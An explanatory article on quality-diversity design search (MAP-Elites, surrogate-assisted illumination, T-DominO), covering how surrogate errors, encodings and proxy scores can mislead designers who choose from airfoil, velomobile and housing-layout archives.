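# Leaving the final choice from a quality-diversity archive to human designers

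## Why designers are given many options instead of one optimum

A quality-diversity algorithm is a search method that returns many good solutions of different kinds instead of one optimum. Engineers and architects can use one early in a project to see what kinds of design are possible before they commit to any. The computer fills a map with designs, and a person then looks through the map and makes the final choice of one or a few of them.

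*Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2018) describes maps of airfoils, the cross-sections of wings, on a grid of 25 by 25 squares. One axis is the height of the airfoil's highest point, and the other is how far along the airfoil that point lies. The method used to describe shapes could not produce some combinations, which leaves 577 squares. Each of these gives a designer the best shape the search found for that height and position, whereas an ordinary optimiser would return only one airfoil overall. The best shape is the one with the least drag, after penalties for losing lift or changing the enclosed area relative to a proven airfoil. Colours mark the scores and show that height affects drag the most, while the position of the highest point has a subtler effect that depends on the height.

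### How MAP-Elites fills the map

Mouret and Clune (2015) describe MAP-Elites, one of the two main algorithms of this family, in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. They also coined the name "illumination algorithm", because the finished map illuminates, or shows, how good a design can be in each region. The user supplies a score, f(x), which assigns a number to any design x, and a few features, b(x), which are the properties that should vary across designs. For a robot, the score might be its speed and the features its height and weight. The algorithm divides the range of each feature into intervals, which together form a grid of cells. The grid and the designs stored in it make up the archive, or map. The highest-scoring design found so far for a cell is its elite.

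Here is a small example with invented numbers. The features are thickness (thin or thick) and the position of the highest point (forward or aft), so the archive has four cells. Higher scores are better. The algorithm begins with random designs, scores them, and puts each in the cell that matches its features. Design A is thin and forward and scores 40. B is thick and forward and scores 55. C is thin and forward like A but scores 52, so the algorithm discards A and puts C in its cell. D is thick and aft and scores 30. The algorithm then repeatedly picks an elite at random, makes a slightly altered copy (a mutation), scores the copy, and stores it if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the design already there.

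| Event | Thin, forward | Thin, aft | Thick, forward | Thick, aft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random designs placed | C: 52 | empty | B: 55 | D: 30 |
| C mutates into E (35) | C: 52 | E: 35 | B: 55 | D: 30 |
| E mutates into F (61) | C: 52 | E: 35 | B: 55 | F: 61 |
| B mutates into G, thick and forward (50) | C: 52 | E: 35 | B: 55 | F: 61 |

Designs compete only with others in the same cell. E is mediocre but enters the archive because its cell is empty, while G, a much better design, is discarded because it loses to B, which shares its cell. F, the best design in the archive, descends from E, the worst. An optimiser that bred only from its top scorers would probably have dropped E before F could appear. Mouret and Clune give this as one reason why MAP-Elites often finds a better single design than conventional search does, though they warn in their preprint that the experiments were preliminary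 and that they planned to redo them.

Some cells stay empty, either because no design with those features can exist or because the search failed to find one, and the map does not show which.

The loop requires a lot of computation. Gaier and colleagues note that one collection of walking patterns for a six-legged robot took twenty million evaluations, and that a single airflow simulation can take hours. Their method, Surrogate-Assisted Illumination (SAIL), therefore does most of the scoring with a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts the simulation's result with much less computation.

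### Where exploits come from

An exploit is a design that scores high because of a gap between the computed score and what the designer wants. MAP-Elites gives exploits an advantage because it compares only computed scores when deciding whether to replace an elite. Suppose F scores 61 but should score 45. Later the search produces H, which is also thick and aft, and whose score of 58 is accurate. The algorithm discards H because 58 is lower than 61. An error in a design's favour therefore helps that design take a cell and keep it. Such errors can come from at least four sources.

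The surrogate model is one source of error. Gaier and colleagues simulated every airfoil in their finished map and found that 90% of the surrogate's drag predictions were within 5% of the simulated value. That is good accuracy for a map that took 1,000 simulations to build, but the predictions for about 58 of the 577 designs were still too high or too low by more than 5%. A designer can catch these errors by simulating only the few designs on the shortlist.

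Simulating again does not help when the simulator is wrong. The "true" drag in that comparison is the simulator's drag, and nobody tested the 577 airfoils in a wind tunnel. Roboticists call the difference between simulated and physical performance the reality gap. Cully and Demiris (2017), in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*, give it as a reason to want a large collection, because the collection holds alternatives when one solution performs worse in reality than in simulation.

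Then there are goals that nobody put into the score. Gaier and colleagues also mapped shells for velomobiles, which are recumbent bicycles inside a streamlined body, and scored them on nothing but drag at 20 metres per second. Smaller shells have less drag. Follow this far enough and the best shell has no volume at all, and no room for a rider. The team's way round the problem was to make volume a feature of the map, so that the designer can browse shells of every size and take one that fits the rider and the machinery. Other requirements stayed outside the score. A thin shell is weak where it is flat, weak enough to buckle at high speed or in strong wind, and the drag figure does not register this. (Curvature, the second feature of that map, bears on stiffness, but it does not measure it.)

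The encoding, meaning the way a list of parameters describes a design, can mislead too. Gaier and colleagues encoded the velomobile shells twice, once with purpose-built curves and once by deforming a base shape, with 16 adjustable numbers in each case. Large, strongly curved shells performed badly next to large, smooth ones in the maps from the deformation encoding, but had no clear disadvantage in the maps from the other encoding. Gaier and colleagues concluded that the pattern was a quirk of the deformation encoding, which could produce very few large, strongly curved shells. This is an exploit only in a loose sense, since each score may be correct for its shape. The comparison is still misleading, because the smooth shells look superior when few curved ones were available to compete with them, and a designer who saw only that map would have no reason to suspect this.

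### Choosing after the search

In conventional optimisation, the designer states preferences first, such as how much weight to give to cost and to range, and the algorithm returns the best design under those weights. The alternative is to generate the designs first and let the designer form a preference while looking at them, which decision researchers call a posteriori articulation of preference.

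In a 1999 conference paper, Rick Balling of Brigham Young University gave the name "design by shopping" to the practice of letting designers explore their options before deciding what they want. According to *Graphical Support Adapted to Designers for the Selection of an Optimal Solution* (Abi Akle, Minel and Yannou, 2015), Balling argued that the usual sequence of formulating a problem, obtaining models and running an optimiser leaves designers unsatisfied. Like consumers, they want to look around, learn what is feasible and what they would have to give up, and only then decide. Simpson, who dates the phrase to 1998 in the lecture *Trade Space Exploration Using Visual Steering and Multi-Dimensional Data Visualization*, argues that it is wrong to assume a decision-maker's preferences can be captured in advance. The lecture includes a screen of raw numbers for dozens of designs, each with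 eleven inputs and seven outputs, under the heading "Which is the best design?", a question nobody can answer from the numbers. In *Design space visualization and its application to a design by shopping paradigm*, Stump, Simpson and colleagues built an interface to make such data legible, so that a person can view many good designs, form a preference and use it to choose.

Later work goes further and argues that people often have no finished preference to capture. Miller, Simpson and colleagues (2013), in *Preference construction, sequential decision making, and trade space exploration*, treat design as a process in which people construct their preferences while satisfying them. Cibulski (2024), who worked closely with real decision-makers, describes preferences in *Visual Analysis for Multi-Attribute Choice* as forming step by step at the moment of choice. If this is right, the final choice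 may be a weaker check on the archive, because everything the archive displays, including the exploits, helps to form the designer's preference. A designer who has scrolled past fifty shells with implausibly low drag may come to expect low drag. This is an inference from the theory, and none of these authors tested it.

In design by shopping, designers long chose from options produced by multi-objective optimisation. This method returns a Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Gaier and colleagues see two weaknesses in the Pareto front as a source of variety. First, when the objectives do not conflict, it shrinks to a few variations on one dominant design. Second, designers often want to see the effect of properties, such as curvature, that they do not want to maximise or minimise. *Prototype Discovery using Quality-Diversity*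 (Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck, 2018) therefore applied design by shopping to quality-diversity archives.

### What designers told Autodesk

Much of this literature relies on one interview study. For *Parameters Tell the Design Story* (2014), Bradner, Iorio and Davis, all then at the research arm of the design-software company Autodesk, interviewed 18 professionals, 15 from architecture and 3 from manufacturing and fabrication. Each interview lasted between an hour and a half and three hours, and most took place at the participant's workplace. Participants' projects included high-rise buildings, hospital wards, an engine manifold and installation art.

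Participants used optimisation tools most often in the earliest, conceptual phase of design, and many treated the computed optimum as a starting point, like a sketch on a napkin. In one high-rise project, the aesthetic designers started from the engineers' structurally optimal form. Participants also returned repeatedly to plots of all the high-performing solutions to pick out ones they found interesting. Some of their criteria would be hard to include in any score. One structural engineer remarked that "slight variations to form, to a designer's eye, are either elegant or fat."

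Participants in the same interviews also found the output hard to digest, and even harder for clients. One had rejected the method outright because, in their view, an architect who produces 1,200 variations has become a computer programmer. Bradner and colleagues worried that so much abstraction might distance designers from their designs or lead them to make important decisions with incomplete information.

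The study shows only that some professionals use optimisers to explore and want more than one answer. It does not report how many of the 18 worked this way, and the interviewers already knew from earlier contacts that many designers did. The tools were ordinary optimisers, not quality-diversity algorithms. Bradner and colleagues also did not evaluate the resulting designs, so the interviews do not show whether people who choose from many options choose well.

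### The argument for a human chooser

Gaier and colleagues start from the interviews and add their own argument that pure optimisation may yield solutions that "overfit" the objectives, whereas a designer with expert knowledge could recognise that a lower-scoring design suits the application better. A design overfits when it is optimised so closely for the score that it does its job poorly, much as a statistical model can fit the quirks of its data so closely that it fails on new cases. *Modeling User Selection in Quality Diversity* (Hagg, Asteroth and Bäck, 2019) gives a reason to expect this often: people cannot state all the requirements in the first phase of a real project, and they can hardly formalise some of them at all.

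A score can leave out a goal that matters to the designer, as the velomobile without a rider illustrates, and an archive does not always solve this problem. MAP-Elites selects for the same score in every cell, so each of the 577 airfoils is the best one found for its cell under the same formula. The archive helps when one of its features happens to correlate with the missing goal, as volume does with room for the rider. When no feature does, every elite may share the same flaw, and choosing among them would not remove it.

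A damaged robot with a stored collection of gaits can find a working one by trying them out, but a designer looking at a grid of airfoils has to judge from a picture, a predicted score and experience. Gaier and colleagues claim only that an expert *could* use that experience to recognise the better design. Their experiments measured drag, prediction error and the computation required, and no designer chose anything from the maps.

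The case for leaving the choice to a person depends on how many designs that exploit flaws in the score a reviewer rejects, and how many sound designs the reviewer rejects with them. It also depends on how fast the reviewing work grows with the archive, since Hagg and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that thousands of designs can hinder an engineer's ability to select the interesting ones. Developers of language models use human judgement earlier, when people compare a model's outputs and those comparisons (preference feedback) are used to train it. Does human judgement protect any better against a flawed score if it comes only after the search has finished?

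## How surrogate-assisted illumination makes a map of airfoils and vehicle shells

SAIL produces a prediction map, an archive of designs that are scored by a surrogate model and mostly have never been run through a flow simulator. The airfoil and velomobile experiments give some idea of how far a designer can trust such a map, because the researchers later simulated every design in it, which a working designer would rarely do.

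### From the first samples to the prediction map

SAIL first simulates a small batch of designs, 50 for the airfoils and 200 for the shells. It chooses them with a Sobol sequence, a standard method for spreading points evenly, so that they cover the range of allowed parameter values. The designs do not need to be good, because they are used only to train the surrogate.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives any design x a predicted score μ(x), called the mean, and an uncertainty σ(x). It assumes that similar designs have similar scores. The similarity of designs a and b is k(a, b) = exp(−½‖a − b‖²), which equals 1 for identical designs and falls towards 0 as their parameters move apart.

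Suppose SAIL has simulated only one design and found it 2 points better than average. Let the uncertainty be 1 for a design that resembles nothing simulated so far. A new design at distance 0.5 has a similarity of 0.88, so its predicted score is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 points above average, with an uncertainty of about 0.47. At distance 2 the similarity is only 0.14, so the simulation provides almost no information about the new design. The prediction drops to 0.27 points above average and the uncertainty rises to 0.99. With many simulated designs, the predicted score relative to the average is μ = kᵀK⁻¹f and the squared uncertainty is σ² = k(x, x) − kᵀK⁻¹k, where f lists the simulated scores relative to the average, k lists the similarity of the new design to each simulated one, K holds the similarities among the simulated designs, and k(x, x) is the new design's similarity to itself.

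SAIL then runs MAP-Elites with the surrogate in place of the simulator. It scores each design by its upper confidence bound, UCB(x) = μ(x) + κσ(x), where κ (kappa) sets how much uncertainty raises the score. This produces the acquisition map, which holds the design with the highest bound in each cell.

Suppose two designs compete for one cell. P resembles several already simulated designs and has a mean predicted score of 60 with an uncertainty of 1. Q is unusual, with a mean of 50 and an uncertainty of 8. With κ = 2, their bounds are 62 and 66, so Q takes the cell although its predicted score is 10 points lower. Simulating P would improve the surrogate very little. Q might be excellent, and even if it isn't, simulating it would improve predictions for similar designs.

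Gaier and colleagues preferred this rule to others such as expected improvement, which compare every candidate with the best design found so far. A tall airfoil has almost no chance of beating the best flat one, so such a rule would simulate very few tall airfoils, even though the map needs good predictions for them too.

SAIL picks ten cells from the acquisition map, again spread evenly, and simulates the designs in them. It adds the results to its data, retrains the Gaussian process and makes a new acquisition map. If Q's simulation returns 48, the retrained model predicts 48 for Q with almost no uncertainty, and P goes back into the cell in Q's place. SAIL repeats this until it has used its budget of 1,000 simulations, which takes 95 rounds for the airfoils and 80 for the shells. Each acquisition map needs 10,000 predictions, so an airfoil run makes nearly a million predictions for its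 1,000 simulations.

At the end, MAP-Elites runs once more with κ = 0, so it ranks designs by the mean alone. The resulting archive is the prediction map. The drop in κ can be large. *Discovering the preference hypervolume* (Hagg, 2021) describes SAIL with κ = 20 during sampling and 0 for the final map. With the invented numbers above, κ = 20 would put Q in the cell, with a bound of 210 against 80 for P, while κ = 0 would put P there, with a mean of 60 against 50.

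### The airfoil experiment

Ten parameters described each airfoil, among them the radius of the leading edge and the angle of the trailing edge. XFOIL, a fast flow solver, computed drag and lift at one angle of attack (2.7 degrees) and one speed (half the speed of sound). Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2017), in *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, give the score as

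score = −log(drag coefficient) × lift penalty × area penalty.

Both penalties compare the airfoil with the RAE2822, a proven design. An airfoil with at least as much lift as the RAE2822 keeps its whole score. Otherwise, the score is multiplied by the square of the airfoil's lift divided by the RAE2822's. The area penalty is (1 − d)⁷, where d is the relative difference in area. An airfoil with 10% too little lift therefore keeps 81% of its score, while one whose area is 10% off keeps only 48%. During the search, the lift penalty is replaced by a second Gaussian process's estimate of the probability that the lift is sufficient. The map shows only the product of all these terms, so designers cannot tell from its colours whether an airfoil has mediocre drag or has low drag and doubtful lift.

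The team compared SAIL with MAP-Elites and with CMA-ES, a standard optimiser. CMA-ES returns a single design, so it had to search each of the 577 reachable cells of the 25 by 25 grid separately, using 1,000 simulations per cell. A variant of CMA-ES with its own surrogate used 100 per cell. Every method ran 20 times from different random starts. The team treated the best design from all 20 CMA-ES runs as the "optimum" for each cell. Those runs used about 11.5 million simulations in total across all cells. The final scores below come from *Aerodynamic Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret, 2017). The simulation counts for the two CMA-ES rows are the budget per cell multiplied by 577.

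| Method | Simulations for one map | Median score, % of optimum |
|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 1,000 | 97.6 |
| MAP-Elites | 100,000 | 91.9 |
| CMA-ES, cell by cell | 577,000 | 98.5 |
| CMA-ES with a surrogate, cell by cell | 57,700 | 98.9 |

SAIL came within a percentage point of CMA-ES with less than one five-hundredth of the simulations. The same paper reports that SAIL's designs were within 5% of the optimum in "nearly half" of the cells. That is hard to reconcile with a median of 97.6%. The two figures presumably come from different ways of averaging over cells and runs.

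These percentages look better than they are, because the score uses the logarithm of drag. A good airfoil in this experiment scores about 5. A score of 97.6% of that is 4.88, and with natural logarithms the difference of 0.12 means about 13% more drag. For MAP-Elites, at 91.9%, the same arithmetic gives about 50% more drag. (A figure caption equates a score of 5 with a drag coefficient of 10⁻⁵, which would imply logarithms to base 10 and larger differences still. Real airfoils have drag coefficients hundreds of times higher than that, so natural logarithms are likelier.)

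Gaier and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the drag predictions on the logarithm, where 90% were within 5%. For scores between 3.5 and 5, a 5% error in the logarithm means an error of about 19 to 28% in the drag itself, so a designer who took the margin to mean 5% of drag would trust the map too much. Lift was harder to predict, with a little over 80% of the predictions within 5%, so more than 100 cells could have larger errors.

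The least accurate drag predictions clustered in a region of the map where XFOIL often failed to reach a valid result. The team discarded failed simulations and moved on to the next design, which left the surrogate with fewer examples from that region. The map still shows designs there because a Gaussian process returns a prediction for any shape.

The team also tested the surrogate on designs it had not selected, comparing its predictions with the simulated drag of the best CMA-ES airfoils. UCB sampling gave about a tenth of the mean squared error of training on evenly spaced designs, and did better than sampling by the mean or the uncertainty alone. The 2017 paper calls the practical importance of this extra accuracy unclear.

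### The velomobile experiment

The surrogate was needed for the vehicle shells but not really for the airfoils, which XFOIL can simulate in a fraction of a second each. Simulating 1,000 shells in OpenFOAM, a full three-dimensional flow simulator, took more than a day, while building and using the surrogate took less than 20 minutes. Ordinary MAP-Elites with 100,000 simulations would have taken over four months.

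In a first version of the experiment, 16 parameters controlled a set of airfoil-like curves that together formed the shell. SAIL filled a 20-by-20 grid of volume and curvature, and the team repeated the run 15 times. For comparison, they gave CMA-ES the same budget with drag as its only goal, and it quickly converged on the smallest shells the encoding allowed. SAIL's map contained both tiny and larger shells. Of the nine shells that Gaier and colleagues picture, the one with the least drag, 0.70 newtons, has so little volume that, as they remark, a rider may not fit inside. They noticed this exploit in the map, but they had designed the score and already knew what it left out.

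The 2018 version used a 25 by 25 grid, 20 runs and two encodings. One encoding was the same set of curves as before, and the other was free-form deformation, which surrounds a base shell with a lattice of control points and bends the shell when the points move. The two encodings gave the same shell when every adjustable number was at the middle of its range.

Gaier and colleagues measured volume and curvature on the finished shape instead of predicting them. To save time over millions of shapes, they measured curvature along only nine lines. A bump between two lines would barely affect the measurement, so a shell could be placed in a low-curvature cell without being smooth all over. This is an inference from their method, and they do not report finding such a shell.

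The surrogate predicted the drag of most shells within 5% for both encodings, this time measured on the force itself. The typical error was under 0.05 newtons with the deformation encoding and under 0.10 with the curves, for shells whose drag ranged from 0.8 to 5.8 newtons. In more than two-thirds of the cells, the best shells from the two encodings also differed by less than 5% in drag, but they often looked different. The curves tended to produce tall, thin shells with a small frontal area, and the deformation encoding produced rounder ones that guided the air smoothly around a larger front.

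### How an encoding made curvature look costly

The deformation encoding made large, strongly curved shells look worse than smooth ones because it could produce so few of them. If curvature itself increased the drag of large shells, the map from the curves should show this too, but in that map volume determines most of the drag. A designer with only the deformation map would probably choose a smooth shell and perhaps give up the stiffness that curvature adds.

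The shortage matters because a cell with few candidates tends to end up with a worse best design. Suppose the candidates for two cells have drag spread evenly between 3 and 5 newtons, but the first cell has 1,000 candidates and the second has three. The best in the first cell will be very close to 3 newtons, while the best in the second will be 3.5 on average. The second cell looks worse on the map, although the shapes that belong in it are just as good.

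More simulation would not have removed the pattern. The maps that Gaier and colleagues compared show simulated drag for every shell, so they contain no surrogate error, yet curvature still appeared to increase drag. Only a second map exposed the pattern, and it required another 1,000 simulations and a different encoding of the shell, which somebody had to build. The team made the comparison to find out how much SAIL depends on its encoding.

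A single map can show signs of an encoding problem. Some cells near the suspicious region stayed empty in the deformation map, which suggests the encoding was at its limit there. Gaier and colleagues also recommend colouring the map by the value of each parameter in turn. If a parameter is at one end of its range in all the best designs, the range is probably too narrow. For the shells this means 16 more maps to read, and the team did not test whether designers would recognise an encoding problem from them.

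### Why errors in the map favour the designs it holds

Even when the surrogate is right on average, it can overrate the design that fills a cell. For example, if ten candidates for a cell would all score 50 in the simulator and the surrogate's errors range from −5 to +5, the candidate with the +5 error fills the cell, and the map shows 55. The designer sees only that candidate's score, which is too high even if the errors cancel out across all ten.

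The first velomobile experiment provides some direct evidence of this. Gaier and colleagues simulated all 400 shells in the map and describe the model as "optimistic", with most shells worse than predicted by only about 0.15 newtons. They do not say why the errors leaned that way, but selection would produce this pattern. Among the shells they picture, an error of that size is under 4% of the drag for the shell with the most drag (4.06 newtons) and over 20% for the one with the least. The airfoil results and the 2018 velomobile results give only the size of the errors, not their direction, so they neither confirm nor contradict the pattern.

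SAIL corrects some of these errors as it runs. An overrated design has a high bound, so it has a good chance of reaching the acquisition map, and once SAIL simulates it, the error disappears. But 950 simulations over 577 cells is fewer than two per cell. MAP-Elites also builds the prediction map after the last simulation, in a final search for the highest means, so no simulation checks the results.

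A simulated design loses its cell if an unsimulated design has a higher prediction. Gaier and colleagues do not count how many simulated designs survive in the 25 by 25 maps. For one illustration, they used the same kind of 1,000-simulation run to draw a prediction map of the shells with 250 by 250 cells. At least 98% of the cells in a full map of that size must hold unsimulated designs. In *Accelerating Evolutionary Design Exploration with Predictive and Generative Models*, Gaier (2020) lists the generation of hundreds of thousands of varied designs in a computationally demanding three-dimensional case among the method's achievements. Generating that many designs takes little computation because their performance is predicted rather than simulated.

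With κ at zero, the final ranking also ignores the uncertainty. A design with a mean of 62 and an uncertainty of 10 beats P, which has a mean of 60 and an uncertainty of 1, and the map shows the winning design in the colour for 62. The published maps show only the score, but the Gaussian process also computes the uncertainty, so a designer's software could display both.

### Simulating a chosen design again

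A designer can simulate a shortlist quickly. The velomobile simulations took more than a day per 1,000 shells, which is a minute and a half or somewhat longer each, so ten shells need less than an hour unless the machine is much slower. If the simulated drag is far above the predicted drag, the designer drops the shell or looks at its neighbours. This check requires no skill in reading shapes, and it works on every overrated design on the shortlist.

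Simulating the chosen design cannot recover designs that the surrogate underrated, because those lost their cells during the search and the designer never sees them. The simulation may also give no valid result if the designer picks an airfoil from the region where XFOIL tends to fail.

The second simulation also repeats any error in the simulator. The surrogate learned from OpenFOAM or XFOIL, so agreement between the two numbers shows only that the surrogate is a good copy. Gaier and colleagues also modelled the velomobile as a bare body, without wheel housings or an opening for the rider's head, so repeating that simulation cannot show how a shell performs once those are added. To check for these problems, the designer needs a more complete model, an independent solver, or a physical test.

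Engineers outside quality-diversity research use the same check. In *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (2026), a genetic algorithm optimised airfoils using surrogate-based scores. The researchers then re-evaluated the selected airfoils with a fully converged run of the flow solver ADflow, solely to verify them and without feeding the results back into the search. Their score averaged drag over three nearby speeds at a fixed lift, whereas the SAIL airfoils had to do well at only one speed and one angle. Averaging gives less reward to a shape that performs well at exactly one speed, a weakness that repeating the simulation under the original conditions would miss.

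### Later work on surrogates

SAIL uses one Gaussian process to cover the whole map. Hagg (2017), in *Hierarchical Surrogate Modeling for Illumination Algorithms*, pointed out that this becomes difficult as maps and parameter lists grow, because training time rises with the cube of the number of simulated designs. Giving every cell its own model is also impractical, since a 64 by 64 grid would need 4,096 models. He proposed a hierarchy of general models for large regions and specialised models for smaller ones. In a preliminary test on airfoils, this reduced the prediction error in many regions.

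Hagg also noted that the search only requires the surrogate to rank shells correctly. If the surrogate overrates every shell in a cell by the same amount, the search still keeps the best shell in that cell. But such a surrogate can mislead a designer, who compares shells from different cells and reads the scores as quantities.

SAIL also needs features that are quick to compute. Volume is, but computing the turbulence behind a building requires its own flow simulation. In his 2021 thesis, Hagg describes an extension, SPHEN (surrogate-assisted phenotypic niching), that uses surrogates to predict the features as well as the score. In a test on simple polygons, SPHEN needed 1,024 exact feature evaluations, while SAIL needed about two million for a similar map. Hagg then applied SPHEN to two-dimensional building outlines, with area and turbulence as features and a low maximum wind speed as the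 goal. One run took 23 hours and produced 494 shapes. He estimates that SAIL would have taken more than five years.

Predicting features introduces a new kind of error. If the predicted turbulence is wrong, the shape lands in the wrong cell, and a designer looking for a calm wake may pick a turbulent one. When Hagg recomputed the true features of a 32 by 32 polygon map, designs moved to other cells and left holes, so he merged the map down to 16 by 16 to close them. For the building outlines, the rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.78 for the score and 0.73 for turbulence. If there are no ties, roughly one pair of shapes in nine is in the wrong order for the score, and one in seven for turbulence. Hagg considers that accurate enough for the search. The plot compares only nine shapes, so these correlations may be rough.

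*Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) lists another surrogate method for such maps beside SAIL, developed by Kent and Branke in 2020. In his thesis, Gaier trained a neural network on the elites that MAP-Elites had found and used it as a new encoding, which made good designs much quicker to generate. If the elites contained exploits or lacked large curved shells, the learned encoding would probably have the same fault, although this is an inference and not a finding from the thesis.

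The work that most directly addresses overrated designs comes from biology. In *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design*, Rimon, Janmohamed and colleagues (2026) describe much the same problem that appears in SAIL. When scores come from a surrogate, keeping the best design per cell can retain overestimated ones. Their case is harder because they search for DNA, RNA and protein sequences using a fixed set of laboratory data and cannot run new experiments during the search. Their method, POME, therefore counts uncertainty against promising designs. It scores a sequence partly by the probability that its true performance exceeds a threshold, and partly by how natural it is according to a model trained on large biological datasets.

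If P's rival has a mean of 62 and an uncertainty of 10, and the threshold is 55, P will almost certainly exceed the threshold, while the rival has about a 76% chance. P would win on this part of the score, whereas SAIL's final map would hold the rival. However, when every design in a cell has a predicted score below the threshold, a larger uncertainty raises the chance of exceeding it, so the rule favours uncertain designs again. An aerodynamic map with one threshold for all its cells would have this problem wherever good scores are impossible, as they may be for very tall airfoils or very large shells.

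Rimon and colleagues report that POME performed 14 to 37% better than earlier quality-diversity methods for fixed data. They measured performance with computer models and a table of known binding strengths, without new laboratory work. POME also differs from the earlier methods in more than its treatment of uncertainty. The gains therefore do not show how much the probability rule would improve a map of airfoils.

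A variant, POME-MO, keeps several designs in each cell, from those with the highest predicted performance to those with the most certain predictions. With shells, a designer could see when a very low predicted drag is also very uncertain, and choose a shell of the same volume and curvature with a more certain prediction. The designer would also have more shells to look through.

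## How maps of building layouts leave some goals to the architect

The airfoil and velomobile maps rank designs by drag, with a penalty or two at most. An architect planning a housing complex has to weigh daylight, noise, wind, cost, carbon and open space against the number of apartments, and no formula covers how the place will look or feel. Gaier, Stoddart and colleagues (2022) at Autodesk Research adapted MAP-Elites to such problems in *T-DominO*. Their method, the Tournament Dominance Objective, combines several objectives (measured goals to maximize) into one score and leaves the goals that nobody can measure to the architect. In the housing project they tested it on, some of the measured goals were stand-ins, simpler quantities that a computer can calculate in place of what the architect wants.

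### One score from several objectives

The simplest way to combine objectives is to add them up, but then somebody has to decide how many apartments a quieter courtyard is worth. T-DominO avoids this by comparing designs with each other. For each objective, it counts the stored designs that a candidate equals or beats, and then it multiplies the counts:

score(x) = ∏ₙ (number of stored designs a with xₙ ≥ aₙ),

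where xₙ is the candidate's value on objective n.

In this example with invented numbers, the objectives are a ventilation score and the percentage of the site that is quiet. The archive holds three designs: J (ventilation 90, quiet 40%), K (ventilation 60, quiet 70%) and L (ventilation 30, quiet 90%).

| Candidate | Ventilation | Quiet area, % | Equalled or beaten on ventilation | Equalled or beaten on quiet | Score |
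|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 70 | 80 | 2 (K, L) | 2 (J, K) | 4 |
| S | 95 | 45 | 3 (J, K, L) | 1 (J) | 3 |
| T | 95 | 30 | 3 (J, K, L) | 0 | 0 |

R and S each win four comparisons, but the balanced design scores higher because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1. For a given total, the product is largest when the counts are equal. T ties for the best ventilation but scores zero because it is the noisiest design.

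In practice the comparison set is much larger. It contains present and past elites from the candidate's own cell and its neighbours. The benchmark tests used the ten most recent elites from each cell up to four cells away, which can add up to hundreds. The set includes past elites because two designs might otherwise keep replacing each other. The algorithm also adds the candidate itself, which the example leaves out, but this makes little difference among hundreds.

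This scoring limits how much an exploit can gain from one very wrong number, because the score depends on how many designs a candidate beats, not by how much. A smaller error can still decide which design wins a cell. If a noise model put S's quiet area at 72% instead of 45%, S would also beat K, score 3 × 2 = 6 and win the cell over R. Errors on a design's weakest objective matter most, since going from one win to two doubles the score. Gaier and colleagues do not discuss such errors, but these effects follow from their formula.

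They also considered another group's proposal to keep a full Pareto front in every cell, but decided against it. An architect can look at a grid with one layout per cell, but a grid of fronts has to be summarised in statistics.

### The five-objective benchmark

To test whether T-DominO avoids lopsided designs, Gaier and colleagues ran it on DTLZ3, a standard mathematical test problem, with five objectives. They compared it with NSGA-II, a widely used multi-objective optimiser that returns a Pareto front. T-DominO's archive had 400 cells, NSGA-II kept 400 designs, and both methods produced the same number of new designs. The team then divided the range of values NSGA-II found for each objective into quartiles. Only 25% of NSGA-II's designs were above the bottom quartile on all five objectives, compared with 99% of T-DominO's.

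The number of objectives makes the low figure for NSGA-II less surprising. If a design has a one in four chance of being poor on each objective, and the chances are independent, then about 24% of designs (0.75⁵) are poor on none of the five. With ten objectives, the share would be under 6%.

About 300 of NSGA-II's 400 designs are useless to an architect who cares about all five goals, compared with about four in a full T-DominO archive. A computer could filter them out if the architect had set a minimum for every goal beforehand. Otherwise, the architect has to open and reject the 300 designs one at a time. The remaining 100 would also offer little variety, because NSGA-II's designs occupied only a tiny part of the feature space.

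The comparison favours T-DominO because it measures the balance that T-DominO selects for, while NSGA-II is built to spread its designs to the extremes. Some clients may want an extreme design. For example, a developer who cares almost entirely about the number of apartments would find few suitable layouts in a T-DominO archive. The benchmark also computes its objectives exactly, so it gives no information about goals that the computer measures badly.

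### What the housing map measures

The housing case used a real residential site. A technique from video games called wave function collapse filled the site with tiles so that neighbouring tiles fitted together as they did in a few sample layouts. The search had four objectives, one constraint and three features: the number of buildings, the amount of open area, and the length of façade per apartment. A layout that met the constraint always beat one that did not.

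The last column of the table is inference. It describes layouts that could score well on each measure without serving the architect's purpose in using it.

| What the architect wants | What the computer measures | How a layout could do well anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh air indoors | How far each room is from the apartment's windows | All the windows are on one sheltered side |
| Carbon storage | Clear space between green areas and buildings | Open lawns where no trees can grow |
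| A quiet site | Share of tiles that a surrogate predicts to be under 50 decibels | The surrogate is wrong, or the noisy tiles are very noisy |
| Enough homes | Number of apartments | Many cramped apartments |
| A way out in an emergency (constraint) | Fewer than five tiles from each apartment to a building core with stairs | The stairs are close but awkward to reach |

Gaier and colleagues describe the carbon objective as the capacity of green areas to store and avoid carbon, but for this study they calculated only the clearance that would let trees grow. This simplification is reasonable for an early sketch, though it means the search rewards empty space around lawns regardless of what is planted there later.

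The noise measure depends on a surrogate trained on simulations of apartment complexes that customers had drawn by hand. The search builds layouts from tiles and looks for unusual layouts, so some may be unlike any in the training data. SAIL would simulate some of these layouts and retrain its surrogate, but the description of the housing search doesn't mention this step. The 50-decibel threshold is another weakness, because it ignores how far above or below 50 a tile is. A tile at 51 decibels counts the same as one at 80.

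These could allow exploits. The paper reports none, but it also doesn't report checking the finished layouts against a full noise or carbon calculation, so readers can't tell whether the archive contained any.

For a follow-up, *Generative Design through Quality-Diversity Data Synthesis and Language Models* (2024), Gaier, Stoddart and colleagues worked with the prefabricated-housing company FactoryOS. The score was now only the share of tiles that were not empty, while carbon storage and privacy became features. Privacy is the kind of feature that *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023), a test of the interactive floor-plan system UC-ME, calls "quantifiable, yet subjective". The follow-up team used MAP-Elites to produce 50,000 layouts, labelled them by their measured features, and trained a small language model on them. An architect can ask the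 resulting system, TileGPT, for a layout with high privacy instead of searching an archive.

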